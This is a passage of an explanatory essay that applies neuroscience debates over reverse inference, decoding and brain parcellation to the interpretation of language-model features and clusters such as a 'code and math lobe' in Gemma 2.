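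*When Math Hurts* (2012) found that people with severe math anxiety had more activity in the posterior insula, a region that many studies connect with pain, while they waited to do mathematics, but not while they did it. The researchers thought a pain-related experience was the best explanation, but acknowledged that this was a form of reverse inference. In Neurosynth, the posterior insula has the highest posterior probability for "pain" of any part of the brain, but that is only 15 to 20%. The prior should presumably be lower for people waiting to solve a problem than in a collection that includes studies where experimenters deliberately burned volunteers' skin. Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* recounts how an Oxford group called the posterior insula the brain's "ouch center" in 2015, and how researchers have since found that it also responds to painless stimuli.

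The base rates in Neurosynth aren't reliable priors either, since they reflect what researchers choose to study and write about. Yarkoni admits this, and says he set the priors at 50% because common words would otherwise dominate rare ones. Any other number would also be an assumption, but as he says, reverse inference requires a prior, because the posterior can't be calculated without one.

Base rates are also a problem for Yarkoni's ranking. "Motor" ranks above "pain" largely because there are so many studies of movement, which reveals little about the cingulate. The posterior is the right measure for guessing a study's topic, but the Bayes factor is better for judging what activity in the region adds to what we already knew. Calzavarini and Cevolani note in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that Poldrack used the Bayes factor in 2006 while Yarkoni recommended the posterior,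 that the two can favour different processes, and that neuroscientists have hardly discussed which to use.

Both measures associate the region with more than pain. When every prior is 50%, posteriors and Bayes factors rank words in the same order. At the point where "pain" scored 82%, Yarkoni found "experiencing" at 86% and "empathic" at 81%. At another point, "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" led with 79%, and "pain" ranked lower. Scores for rare words are erratic, which is why Lieberman and Eisenberger preferred z-scores. Yarkoni replies that when there are too few studies for a fair comparison, researchers should wait for more.

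### What "selective" means

In their response to Yarkoni's first critique, Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguished two meanings of "selective". In the strong sense, the region is selective for pain "if pain and only pain activates" it. In the weak sense, pain only has to activate the region more reliably than the other processes of interest do. They said they had meant the weak sense, and would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in their title.

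Under the weak definition, the result depends on which rival processes the researcher finds interesting. Lieberman and Eisenberger's main analysis compared pain with executive control, conflict and salience. It left out fear, reward and the control of bodily functions such as heart rate, all of which Neurosynth also associates with the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC). Yarkoni wrote that, by the same standard, someone else could leave out pain and publish a paper called "The dACC is selective for fear".

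Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that fear and bodily arousal belong with pain in one family of distress-related processes, and that they were really arguing against the view that the region's function is purely cognitive. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is about distress, and their title was about pain. Yarkoni proposed that a region should count as selective for a process only if it is robustly associated with that process and negligibly associated with every other readily available candidate, and only if the researchers have included the main candidates in the literature. His definition seems closer to what most readers would understand by "selective."

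Even a comparison with every candidate could be unfair, because some mental states are easier to produce in a scanner than others. A heated plate on the arm reliably causes real pain, while studies of disgust or fear mostly show people unpleasant pictures, which are mild compared with everyday experiences. If the cingulate played the same part in pain and in emotion, pain studies would still find it active more often. Yarkoni suspects something like this is happening, since large areas of the brain seem more strongly associated with pain than with almost anything else in Neurosynth, and hardly any show the opposite.

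### The letter and the response

In 2016 ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Poldrack and Yarkoni, published a letter against the claim, titled *Pain in the ACC?* They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be selective for pain and collected the 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and classified the topics by hand rather than by word counts. Only 12% were about pain, and half were about some aspect of cognition. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) gives the shares for attention (19%), memory (12%), emotion (12%) and language (8%).

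These figures are good evidence against treating activity in the region as a sign of pain, since the inference would be wrong about seven times out of eight, but they are weaker evidence against the region responding preferentially to pain. Attention might lead the list because researchers study it a lot, and the letter doesn't report how common each topic is among studies that did not activate the region. If about 3.5% of all studies involve pain, then 12% is more than three times the base rate. This comparison is rough, because the 3.5% comes from counting a word and the 12% from classifying topics. But it fits with Yarkoni's position, since he had already accepted that parts of the region respond preferentially to pain.

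Wager and colleagues also cited recordings of individual neurons. Only a small minority of neurons in the region are related to pain, they wrote, and others are active during foraging, attention, movement or the expectation of a reward. They called it a mistake to look for a one- or two-word description of about 550 million neurons.

Lieberman and colleagues responded that a flaw in the letter's analysis understated the region's contribution to pain. They presented posterior probabilities for the whole region, and also appealed to a different kind of evidence, half a century of research on brain damage and single neurons in several species. If damage to the cingulate makes pain less distressing, as Lieberman and Eisenberger say it does in humans and animals, then the region matters for pain. It might matter just as much for other things, so the damage alone wouldn't show that it is selective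 for pain. What the region does is still an open question. Yao, Liu and colleagues recently wrote in *Book of Posters* that there is limited evidence for one of the leading candidates, a general process of adapting to threats and errors.

### When reverse inference works

Some neuroscientists now speak of the "reverse inference fallacy", a phrase that Poldrack says he would never use in a review. Defences of the method succeed to different degrees.

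Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, argued for calculating the probabilities within a single task. Suppose a region is active in 60% of all experiments that involve the sounds of words and in 40% of all other experiments. The Bayes factor is only 1.5, but many of those other experiments may involve music or hand movements. If we consider only silent reading, the region might be active 60% of the time when readers sound out the words in their heads and 10% of the time when they don't. The Bayes factor is then 6, because limiting the comparison to one task removes most of the alternative explanations for the region's activity.

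When Hutzler's paper first appeared online, Poldrack agreed with its analysis in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013). He and Anthony Wagner had made a similar case in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), where they used activity in well-understood parts of the prefrontal cortex to tell the processing of speech sounds from the processing of meaning. But he objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They mostly use it for unfamiliar tasks, where they don't know what to expect and have no earlier data from a similar task, so Hutzler's defence, though sound, covers few of the inferences that worried Poldrack.

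The philosopher Edouard Machery proposes avoiding the problem of priors by dropping them. As Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise his account, researchers should only compare how probable each hypothesis makes the observed activity. If a region is active in 60% of cases when people use one strategy and in 15% when they use another, its activity favours the first strategy by four to one, regardless of what anyone believed beforehand. This is often what an experimenter with two rival theories wants to know. The ratio doesn't establish that either theory is probably true, since people might be using a third strategy that nobody has thought of. When both theories predict the activity equally well, the ratio is 1 and the activity favours neither. *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* warns against the "consistency fallacy" of counting brain data in favour of a theory merely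 because the two are compatible.

Calzavarini and Cevolani themselves defend reverse inference as a form of abduction, or reasoning from a fact to a possible explanation of it. They distinguish a strong use, which accepts the best available explanation, from a weak use, which only selects or suggests hypotheses for testing. Their main example of the strong use is Lieberman and Eisenberger's argument, which has the familiar weakness that the best explanation someone has considered may still be a bad one.

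The weak use of reverse inference, as a source of hypotheses, is much easier to justify, and Poldrack recommended it in 2011. Pauli and colleagues, for example, used Neurosynth to look for functions of the striatum other than reward. They found that one part was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had usually attributed to the cortex. This association is a reason to investigate whether that part of the striatum does arithmetic, even if it doesn't show that it does.

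### Decoding patterns of activity

Another response to Poldrack's criticism is to replace single regions with patterns across the whole brain. In a typical decoding study, volunteers are in the scanner while they do tasks that the experimenters have chosen. The experimenters label each scan with its task and use most of the scans to train a classifier. If x is the list of activity readings from thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, a simple classifier learns a weight for each cube, w, and a constant, b. It then calculates

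score = w · x + b

and assigns the scan to one task if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. The experimenters test it on scans that they held back from the training.

The classifier needs no prior assumption about which region does what, and it can combine thousands of readings that would each be nearly useless alone. Researchers also measure its accuracy on new data instead of estimating it from old papers. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* discusses a classifier that Wager and colleagues trained to tell painful heat from harmless warmth. It correctly identified 93% of the painful cases and 93% of the painless ones. That gives a Bayes factor of 93 / 7, or about 13, which counts as strong evidence.

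It is strong evidence within that experiment, where the only alternative to pain was warmth. Lieberman and Eisenberger point out that a classifier trained on pain and its absence can't show whether a region responds just as much to working memory. A broader set of tasks makes the result more convincing, and some decoding studies do compare many. But a larger problem remains even if a classifier can recognise every task in the set.

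### Why decodable information need not be used

Information is decodable if an experimenter can extract it from a recording, and used if what the system does next depends on it. Weiskopf draws a related distinction between two kinds of reverse inference. Predictive reverse inference treats activity as a reliable sign of a mental process. Functional reverse inference adds that the sign is reliable because the active tissue is carrying out the process.

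Doctors often diagnose a disease from signs that don't cause it. The level of hemoglobin A1C in the blood, for example, is a good indicator of diabetes but doesn't cause it. In the brain, suppose that one region carries out a process and also sends signals to a second region, which plays no part in it. Activity in either region would predict the process equally well, but damage to the second would leave the process intact. If the process were lying, a court would be interested in a reliable scan of either region, but someone trying to explain how people lie would be interested only in the region that carries out the process.

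Weiskopf (2021) argues in *What Decoding Can't Do* that many decoding studies blur this distinction. Soon and colleagues let volunteers decide freely whether to add or subtract some numbers. A classifier could predict the choice from brain activity four seconds before the volunteers were aware of their decision, with 59% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. If its errors were evenly split between the two choices, that is a Bayes factor of about 1.4. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the brain regions "encode freely chosen abstract intentions". Even perfect prediction would not have justified that conclusion, since the activity might reflect something that merely tends to come before one choice or the other.

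Tasks can also differ in ways that are unrelated to the process of interest. If volunteers press a button with the left hand in one task and the right hand in another, a classifier can tell the tasks apart from activity in the motor cortex alone. Weiskopf therefore rejects the principle, implicit in many studies, that tasks must involve different mental processes if a classifier can distinguish them. He cites a study by Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson in which dozens of separate regions each contained enough information to identify the task 30 to 50% of the time. Probably not all of these regions were carrying out the processes that defined the tasks.

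Even a large weight on a region doesn't mean that the region contains the information. Weiskopf describes a case, from work by Haufe and colleagues, in which the classifier gives twice as much weight to a region with no information about the task as to the region that has it. A simple version shows how this can happen. Let s be a signal that is 1 when a person is about to add and 0 when they are about to subtract, and let d be a disturbance from the scanner that varies from moment to moment. Suppose the readings from two regions are

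region A = s + 2d

region B = d

Region B reflects only the disturbance and plays no part in the person's arithmetic, but a classifier needs it to remove the disturbance from A's reading. Since A − 2B = s, giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −2 recovers the signal perfectly. If the disturbance is 3 when the person is about to add, the readings are 7 and 3, and the result is 7 − 6 = 1. If it is 5 when they are about to subtract, the readings are 10 and 5, and the result is 10 − 10 = 0. Region A alone would have been misleading, since its reading was higher for subtraction.

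The experimenter added the classifier in this example, and its accuracy doesn't show whether any part of the brain also subtracts one reading from the other. Similarly, decoding information that is present in a region doesn't show whether the region uses it. Weiskopf notes that classifiers can identify complex visual features from activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, although there is no strong reason to think that this area computes with those features. Decoding objects from the retina is a more extreme case of the same problem.

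A failure to decode is no more conclusive. In monkeys, recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex can reveal which face the animal is looking at, while classifiers trained on brain scans of the same area cannot, probably because neurons with similar responses are too scattered for a scanner to pick out.

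## How much does an active math lobe tell us about what the model is doing?

Li and colleagues named their lobes from a bar chart of how often each lobe is the most active in each type of document. The chart gives the probability that the code and math lobe is the most active if the text is mathematical, which is a forward inference. Someone who sees that this lobe is the most active and wants to know whether the text is mathematical needs the reverse probability. That also depends on how common mathematical text is, which the chart doesn't show because the shares for each document type add up to one, however rare the type is.

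Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lobe leads in 80% of mathematical blocks and 15% of all others. The Bayes factor is 80 / 15, or about 5.3, more than twice what Poldrack found for Broca's area and language. In a corpus of 10,000 blocks, the results would be:

| | Mathematics is 5% of the text | Mathematics is 50% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical blocks in which the lobe leads | 400 of 500 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
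| Other blocks in which the lobe leads | 1,425 of 9,500 | 750 of 5,000 |
| **Probability of mathematics if the lobe leads** | **22%** | **84%** |
| Probability of mathematics if another lobe leads | 1.2% | 19% |

If mathematics makes up 5% of the text, inferring mathematics whenever the math lobe leads will be wrong almost four times out of five. The lobe is much more useful for ruling mathematics out. When another lobe leads, the odds of mathematics fall by 76%, whereas an inactive Broca's area lowered the odds of language by only 12%.

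The 15% is also an average over all non-mathematical text, and the real lobe leads on code as well as mathematics. If mathematics is 5% of the corpus, code is 10%, and the lobe also leads in 80% of the code blocks, then 800 of the 1,825 blocks in which it leads are code, 400 are mathematics and 625 are something else. "Code" would then be a better guess than "mathematics". The Bayes factor depends on the mix of non-mathematical text. Without the code, the lobe leads in only 625 of the 8,500 non-mathematical blocks, and the Bayes factor rises to about 11. If code is the only alternative to mathematics, the Bayes factor is 1, so the lobe's lead doesn't help distinguish them.

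### Base rates are easier to count in a model

Researchers can measure base rates for a language model directly instead of taking them from published experiments. They can label a random sample of blocks from the text they care about, such as a month of a chatbot's conversations, and run them through the model. They can then count how often the math lobe leads and how many of those blocks are mathematical, without assuming a prior of 50% or using Bayes' theorem. They also get every feature's coefficient at every token, with no scanner noise.

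Li and colleagues could calculate the reverse probabilities for the Pile by dividing the counts they already have by each lobe's total instead of each document type's total. These probabilities would hold only for text with a similar mix of sources. In the illustration, an algebra tutor might be closer to the 84% column and a general-purpose chatbot to the 22% column.

Processes are much harder to count, because people can label a block of text as mathematical but can't see from the text whether the model is adding two numbers as it reads. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) explain in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* that brain imagers have the same difficulty. The BrainMap database mostly records which task people did, not which processes the task involved. Researchers used the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract of more than 1,800 papers, assuming that the task isolates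 a process called working memory.

### What "math" could refer to

Even the 84% is only the probability that a text has a certain label, and for the published lobes that label is the document's source. "Math" could also refer to a notation, a topic, or an operation such as carrying a digit. These often occur together, but it is easy to think of texts that have only one of them:

| Text | Mathematical source | Mathematical notation | About mathematics | Needs a sum with a carry |
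|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acknowledgements in a number theory paper | yes | no | no | no |
| A reaction rate in a chemistry paper, written in LaTeX | no | yes | no | no |
| A newspaper obituary of a geometer | no | no | yes | no |
| "Dinner was thirty-eight pounds and the taxi seven, so we spent forty-five" | no | no | no | yes |

A lobe that tracked any one of these properties could lead on most documents from mathematical sources, because those documents usually have all four. Only the sentence about the taxi requires addition, and it would probably be counted as dialogue if texts were grouped by source. Running many such texts through the model would be an easy way to find out which property the lobe tracks.

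Ma and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in single features. They compared web text with two collections of worked reasoning, one of which consists of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with solutions. Some features separated these collections from web text and didn't simply respond to a few inserted words. Many of these features responded to phrases such as "We are given" or "Let's break down", which are common in explanations of all kinds.

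They also give a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose a worked solution adds two vectors of length 1 to the residual stream. One is a cue that always points in the same direction. The other is the content of the solution, which varies between solutions and is spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the autoencoder's features are exactly these 101 perpendicular directions and the penalty λ is 1, the best coefficients are the original amounts reduced by 0.5, with anything smaller than 0.5 set to zero. The cue keeps half its strength and the content disappears, although the two were equally large.

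The calculation suggests that a cluster of features from mathematical text could contain a lot of notation and stock phrases but little of the mathematics. It doesn't prove that an autoencoder can't detect operations, because a real one could learn features for common combinations of those directions. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation for their experiments.

### Cognitive ontology and neural reuse

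Neuroscientists use the term "cognitive ontology" for the problem of which mental processes exist and how they relate to one another. Poldrack and Yarkoni write that an eighteenth-century psychologist could have listed the mental faculties, but virtually no psychologist today could name the parts of the mind. They quote four different definitions of working memory from recent papers. They think it very unlikely that any one brain region or network corresponds neatly to a concept like that, just as nobody expects to find a single gene for it. As a remedy, they propose a public database, the Cognitive Atlas, which sets out the concepts, the tasks and the supposed links between them so that researchers can at least see where they disagree.

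Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested in 2005 that researchers should name a brain region after an operation shared by all the tasks that activate it. Their example was part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, which is active in a wide variety of tasks. These all seem to require combining perception with movement, so Price and Friston called the region's function "sensorimotor integration". If the label is right, reverse inference is safe, because activity in the region always means this operation is under way, but the conclusion is vaguer. Similarly, "handling formal notation" might be a more reliable name for the code and math lobe than "math", but it would be less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model is adding.

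A label based on one kind of task can be misleading if the same brain region serves many kinds. Anderson argued in *Neural reuse* (2010) that it is normal for brain circuits established for one purpose to acquire others without losing the original. Broca's area, which is associated with language, is also active when people prepare movements, recognize actions and imagine human motion.

Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, measured how widespread this is. They sorted 1,138 imaging experiments into 11 domains, such as language, emotion and vision, and divided the brain into 78 regions. For each region they considered only the domain with the largest share of its activity, which is the best case for reverse inference. If all 11 domains are equally likely beforehand, the prior is 9%. Activity in an average region raised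 it to about 29%. (They report this as a Bayes factor of 3.14, but they define that as the posterior divided by the prior. The ratio used for the lobe would be about 4.)

Smaller regions were more selective. Across 595 of them, the average posterior was about 40%, though only two were active in just one domain. The 40% may be too high, because the average small region had data from fewer than 11 experiments, and regions with more experiments tended to be active in more domains.

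These results don't show what the regions do. As Anderson and Pessoa say, each region might perform one operation that many tasks need, or different operations in different circumstances. Reuse also might not be a general principle of brain organization. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a commentary on Anderson's paper, points out that reuse also occurs in chemistry, genetics, physics and linguistics, and suggests that the examples in the brain could have separate causes that happen to produce similar results. For interpreting a lobe, it is enough that reuse is common, whatever explains it.

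If Gemma has features that add numbers, they should be useful for restaurant bills, dates and football scores as well as algebra. They would fire in many types of document, so they would correlate fairly weakly with purely mathematical features, and the clustering might place them outside the math lobe. The math lobe would probably include a feature that keeps track of brackets.

### Labels that change with the text

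The label researchers give to part of a model can depend on which texts they use to interpret it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with an early Google language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, taken from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and online novels. For selected neurons in the last layer, they then read the ten sentences from each collection that activated the neuron most. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets were about events on particular dates, and those from the novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

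Pairs of annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top-scoring sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. However, they also found patterns in 82% of the lists of top-scoring sentences for randomly chosen directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences.

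Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also covers only a narrow range of English. They did find some directions with a more general meaning. When they paired neurons with common words, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in 23% to 30% of pairs in any one collection. This was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs.

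A more varied corpus should reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that using the Pile does this, at least for neurons that predict one particular next token, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text.

In a more recent study of autoencoder features, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model label about 250 features in each of two models, and had another use the labels to predict where the features fire. They repeated this with the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and computer code. The wording of the labels stayed similar across these datasets, unlike the interpretations of neuron 221, but the accuracy of a given feature's label varied a great deal. By one of the four scoring methods, the ten features with the best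 labels on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than would be expected by chance.

Some of that is noise, since with three of the four methods even a fresh sample from the same corpus gave a nearly unrelated top ten. Average accuracy was steadier, but not high. Labels for the smaller model scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on the four corpora when used to tell passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect labels would score 1.

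Some published labels are wrong. Neuronpedia describes one feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but sentences written to fit that description do not activate it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) traces its activity to the word "Hates" in film titles.

### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

All of these labels describe what makes a feature fire, which can be quite different from its effect on what the model writes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

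Researchers compared labels based on the passages that activate a feature with labels based on the tokens it promotes, for thousands of features in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. They gave each label two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature and, separately, each of two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

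For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the usual input-based labels passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49% of the time. Output-based labels passed the output test 55 to 57% of the time. Labels based on both kinds of evidence gained another 6 to 10 percentage points on each test. In a manual comparison of the input-based and output-based labels for 100 Gemma features, 41 pairs were similar, 46 were complementary or differed in abstraction, and 13 had no clear relation.

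Looking at a feature's outputs can also correct for a narrow corpus. Neuronpedia lists some of Gemma's features as "dead" because they never fired on the site's text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that these features promote to write prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the residual stream but only 9% of those from the MLPs.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied how features' input and output roles vary with depth. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that would score highest if the model converted the feature's direction directly into token scores. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. They measured its output score by amplifying the feature after the words "In my experience," and recording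 how much more probable the highest-ranked token on the list became.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately had no recognizable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of zero. Amplifying it by the right amount led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

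Dropping features with low output scores improved steering, but by less than the headline figure of two to three times. On a public benchmark, the remaining features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.55, compared with 0.19 in the benchmark's original results. But Arad and colleagues got 0.29 when they ran the test themselves without dropping any features, so the selection slightly less than doubled the score. In layer 31, it raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.47. Asking the model for the desired content scored about 1.07 in both cases. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for producing it.

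Li and colleagues found the code and math lobe in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the thirteenth of 26 layers. At that depth, a typical feature does little to promote the tokens on its list. It could still matter a great deal, because the 13 later layers can use it. For example, a feature that carries the one in addition would change "thirty-five" to "forty-five" in one sum and "sixty-two" to "seventy-two" in another. It would have no fixed list of words to promote, so its output score could be close to zero even if the model couldn't add without it.

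## Do brain regions have boundaries that do not depend on the method?

In Poldrack's data, activity in Broca's area became a weaker sign of language as he widened the cube he used to represent it. What a region's activity indicates therefore depends partly on where researchers draw its border. Neuroscientists call a division of the brain into non-overlapping regions a parcellation, and the regions parcels. Different methods should find the same borders if those borders are features of the brain. A parcel whose borders come from the method can still be useful for summarising data, but it may not have a single function of its own.

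### Where the borders come from

The oldest method divides the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, by its cell layers. The thickness of the layers and the size of their cells stay much the same across one stretch of tissue and then change abruptly. Korbinian Brodmann published a famous map of these changes in 1909. *Imaging-based parcellations of the human brain* (Eickhoff, Yeo and Genon, 2018) explains that the early mapmakers drew by hand and their results depended heavily on the observer. Later researchers detected the borders with software and distinguished more than 200 areas. This method needs dead tissue, so nobody can compare the borders with activity in the same brain.

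A second method uses brain activity at rest. A volunteer lies in the scanner without a task, and the signal fluctuates in each voxel, the small cube of tissue that the scanner records as one unit. Researchers correlate each voxel's signal with the signals from the rest of the brain, then group voxels with similar patterns of correlation into the same parcel. Li and colleagues grouped features in a similar way, using blocks of text instead of moments in a scan.

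Researchers can also pool published experiments and group the parts of the brain that tend to be active in the same kinds of task. They have divided the insula this way, using studies of movement, thinking and emotion. Such a map presumably reflects the biases of the literature, as Neurosynth does.

Finally, researchers can combine several measures. In 2016 Glasser and colleagues mapped the thickness of the cortex, its myelin content (myelin is the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), correlations in its activity at rest and its responses to tasks. According to *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, they calculated where each measure changes most steeply and drew borders, partly by hand, where the steep places for different measures overlapped. This gave 180 areas in each hemisphere. According to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*,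 they used the average of 210 healthy young adults, and earlier researchers had already described 83 of the areas.

Different measures can disagree even when all of them are accurate. Eickhoff and colleagues give the example of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Its cell structure changes from the inner side to the outer side, while its connections to the rest of the brain change from front to back, so a map based on cells would divide it in a different direction from a map based on connections.

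### Why an algorithm asked for k parcels returns k

Eickhoff and colleagues distinguish two general procedures. Boundary mapping searches for places where a measure changes abruptly between neighbours. Clustering groups voxels that resemble one another, and k-means is one of the simplest clustering methods. The researcher chooses a number, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the data, each representing a typical pattern of activity. It assigns every voxel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its voxels, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Like the algorithm that produced the lobes, k-means does not check whether the data contain k groups, or any groups.

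Suppose twelve voxels lie in a row, and some measured property rises in equal steps from 1 in the first to 12 in the last. This row has no natural border. The best division into two parcels puts a border after the sixth voxel. The best division into three puts borders after the fourth and eighth, and none after the sixth. From some starting positions, k-means will instead produce parcels of three, four and five voxels. Because its result can depend on the starting positions, Boukhdhir, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran k-means from several random starts in *Unraveling reproducible dynamic states of individual brain functional parcellation*.

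A border can also be reproducible without being real. If the researcher scanned the row again and got the same twelve values, the best three parcels would be the same.

The published brain maps that Eickhoff and colleagues list for download have between 7 and 1,000 parcels, and a single 2010 study supplied nine versions with 7 to 444. Researchers often judge a map by its homogeneity, which is how strongly the voxels within a parcel correlate with one another. But Luo and Constable (2022) found in *Inside information* that homogeneity rose across atlases of 268, 368 and 1,041 parcels. Small parcels are more uniform partly because neighbouring voxels tend to behave alike, so finer maps tend to score higher whether or not the additional borders exist.

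A fairer test compares maps with the same number of parcels and includes some maps that ignore brain activity. Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Human Brain Mapping*, evaluated 10 methods for mapping individuals and 24 for mapping groups. They built their own group maps from scans of 100 people and tested them on 100 others. Their baselines included random parcels and parcels that k-means made from voxel positions alone. They assessed how reproducible each map was, how well it fitted the correlations at rest, whether it agreed with task responses, myelin and cell structure, and how it affected analyses of brain networks. No method was best on every measure. They could not measure accuracy directly because neuroscientists have no accepted true map to use for comparison.

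The choice of parcellation can change a study's results. In *Inter-subject and inter-parcellation variability of resting-state whole-brain dynamical modeling*, Popovych, Jung and colleagues (2021) simulated the brains of 272 people as networks with one oscillator per parcel. Their choice among 11 parcellations strongly affected how well the simulated activity matched the real scans.

### Borders that move with the task

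In *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual* (2020), Salehi and colleagues found that parcel borders moved substantially when they drew the parcels separately for different tasks. They used repeated scans of one person and replicated the results in two independent datasets. Their findings challenge the assumption behind all of the above that each brain has one map to find.

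The changes were also systematic. Luo and Constable report that Salehi and colleagues could use the sizes of the parcels to predict which task a person was doing and how well they did it, which would not be possible if the borders moved at random.

Luo and Constable applied the same method to 493 people, each scanned during seven tasks and twice at rest. The method starts with a standard atlas of 268 parcels and picks one representative voxel in each. It then assigns every voxel to the representative it most resembles, while keeping each parcel in one piece. For each of the nine conditions, they combined the individual maps by majority vote. On average, 80% of the voxels in a parcel at rest belonged to the same parcel in all nine maps. The figure was 43% for the least stable parcel and 96% for the most stable.

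The method guarantees some of the stability that the 80% average suggests. It fixes the number of parcels and usually picks a representative near the middle of the original parcel, so the middle hardly ever moves. A less constrained method might have found larger changes, though some of them could have been noise.

Critics of this work object that small changes in activity could redraw the whole map. For example, if the last voxel in the row of twelve jumps from 12 to 30 and the other eleven stay the same, the best three parcels become the last voxel alone and two parcels that divide the rest near the middle. The border after the fourth voxel moves, although nothing near it changed. On this view, the borders reflect the algorithm more than the brain. *Structure–function relationships across scales* (Constable, 2026) calls this a "Butterfly-effect" argument, after the idea from chaos theory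 that tiny causes can have enormous effects.

Constable replies that extensive changes occur even when the borders stay fixed. In the study with Luo, the researchers calculated the homogeneity of every parcel in a standard atlas and trained a classifier to recognise the nine conditions from these values alone. The classifier was right far more often than the one time in nine expected by chance. It could also tell almost any two conditions apart, except for the two scans at rest, where its accuracy was 48%, close to chance. It worked about equally well with 268, 368 and 1,041 parcels, and it still worked when each parcel contained only the voxels that had stayed in place in all nine maps.

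This reply rules out the possibility that the changes are purely an artifact of the algorithm, because the correlations between voxels depend on the task even when the parcels are held fixed. But it doesn't show how far the borders move. A classifier can succeed with small differences if they are reliable, and an algorithm that exaggerates small differences will exaggerate a reliable one in the same way each time. Some of the differences may also come from what was on the screen, since 9 of the 20 most informative parcels were in the occipital lobe, which processes vision.

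The dispute also depends on what "function" means. Constable defines it as different subsets of neurons acting together under different conditions, so a change in correlations is by definition a change in functional organization. Li and colleagues similarly defined features that fire together as "functionally similar". Someone who uses "function" to mean the work that a piece of tissue does could accept all the data and still think that each piece does the same work in every task, and that only the other pieces it works with change.

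### Differences inside a parcel

The tissue within a parcel is probably not uniform, however its borders are drawn. Luo and Constable estimate that a parcel in a 400-parcel atlas contains about 40 million neurons, and they doubt that all of these respond to the same inputs. Averaging the signal over a parcel hides any differences between its neurons.

Some demonstrations of such differences are less convincing than others. *Supervised brain node and network construction under voxel-level functional imaging* examines one parcel of 364 voxels, which form 66,066 pairs. A stronger correlation between the two voxels went with a lower score on a measure of cognition for 44% of the pairs and a higher score for 56%. But none of these associations was stronger than 0.12, and weak associations scattered around zero would also split roughly in half.

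Boukhdhir and colleagues found better evidence of variety in ten people who each spent five hours at rest in the scanner. They divided the recordings into windows of about three minutes and used k-means to map the brain in each window. They then chose a single voxel, collected the parcels that contained it in the different windows, and grouped similar parcels into "states". When they did this separately for each half of a person's recordings, the average maps of matching states often correlated above 0.9. A voxel in the dorsal anterior cingulate, the region at the centre of the dispute about pain, had more states than a voxel in the visual cortex. They conclude that an ordinary parcellation averages several distinct arrangements into one. This might partly explain why researchers have struggled to give the cingulate a single function.

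### Evidence for stable borders

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*, for which Laumann, Gordon and colleagues (2015) recorded 14 hours of one person's brain activity at rest, in 84 sessions over more than a year. They used boundary mapping, which doesn't require choosing the number of parcels in advance.

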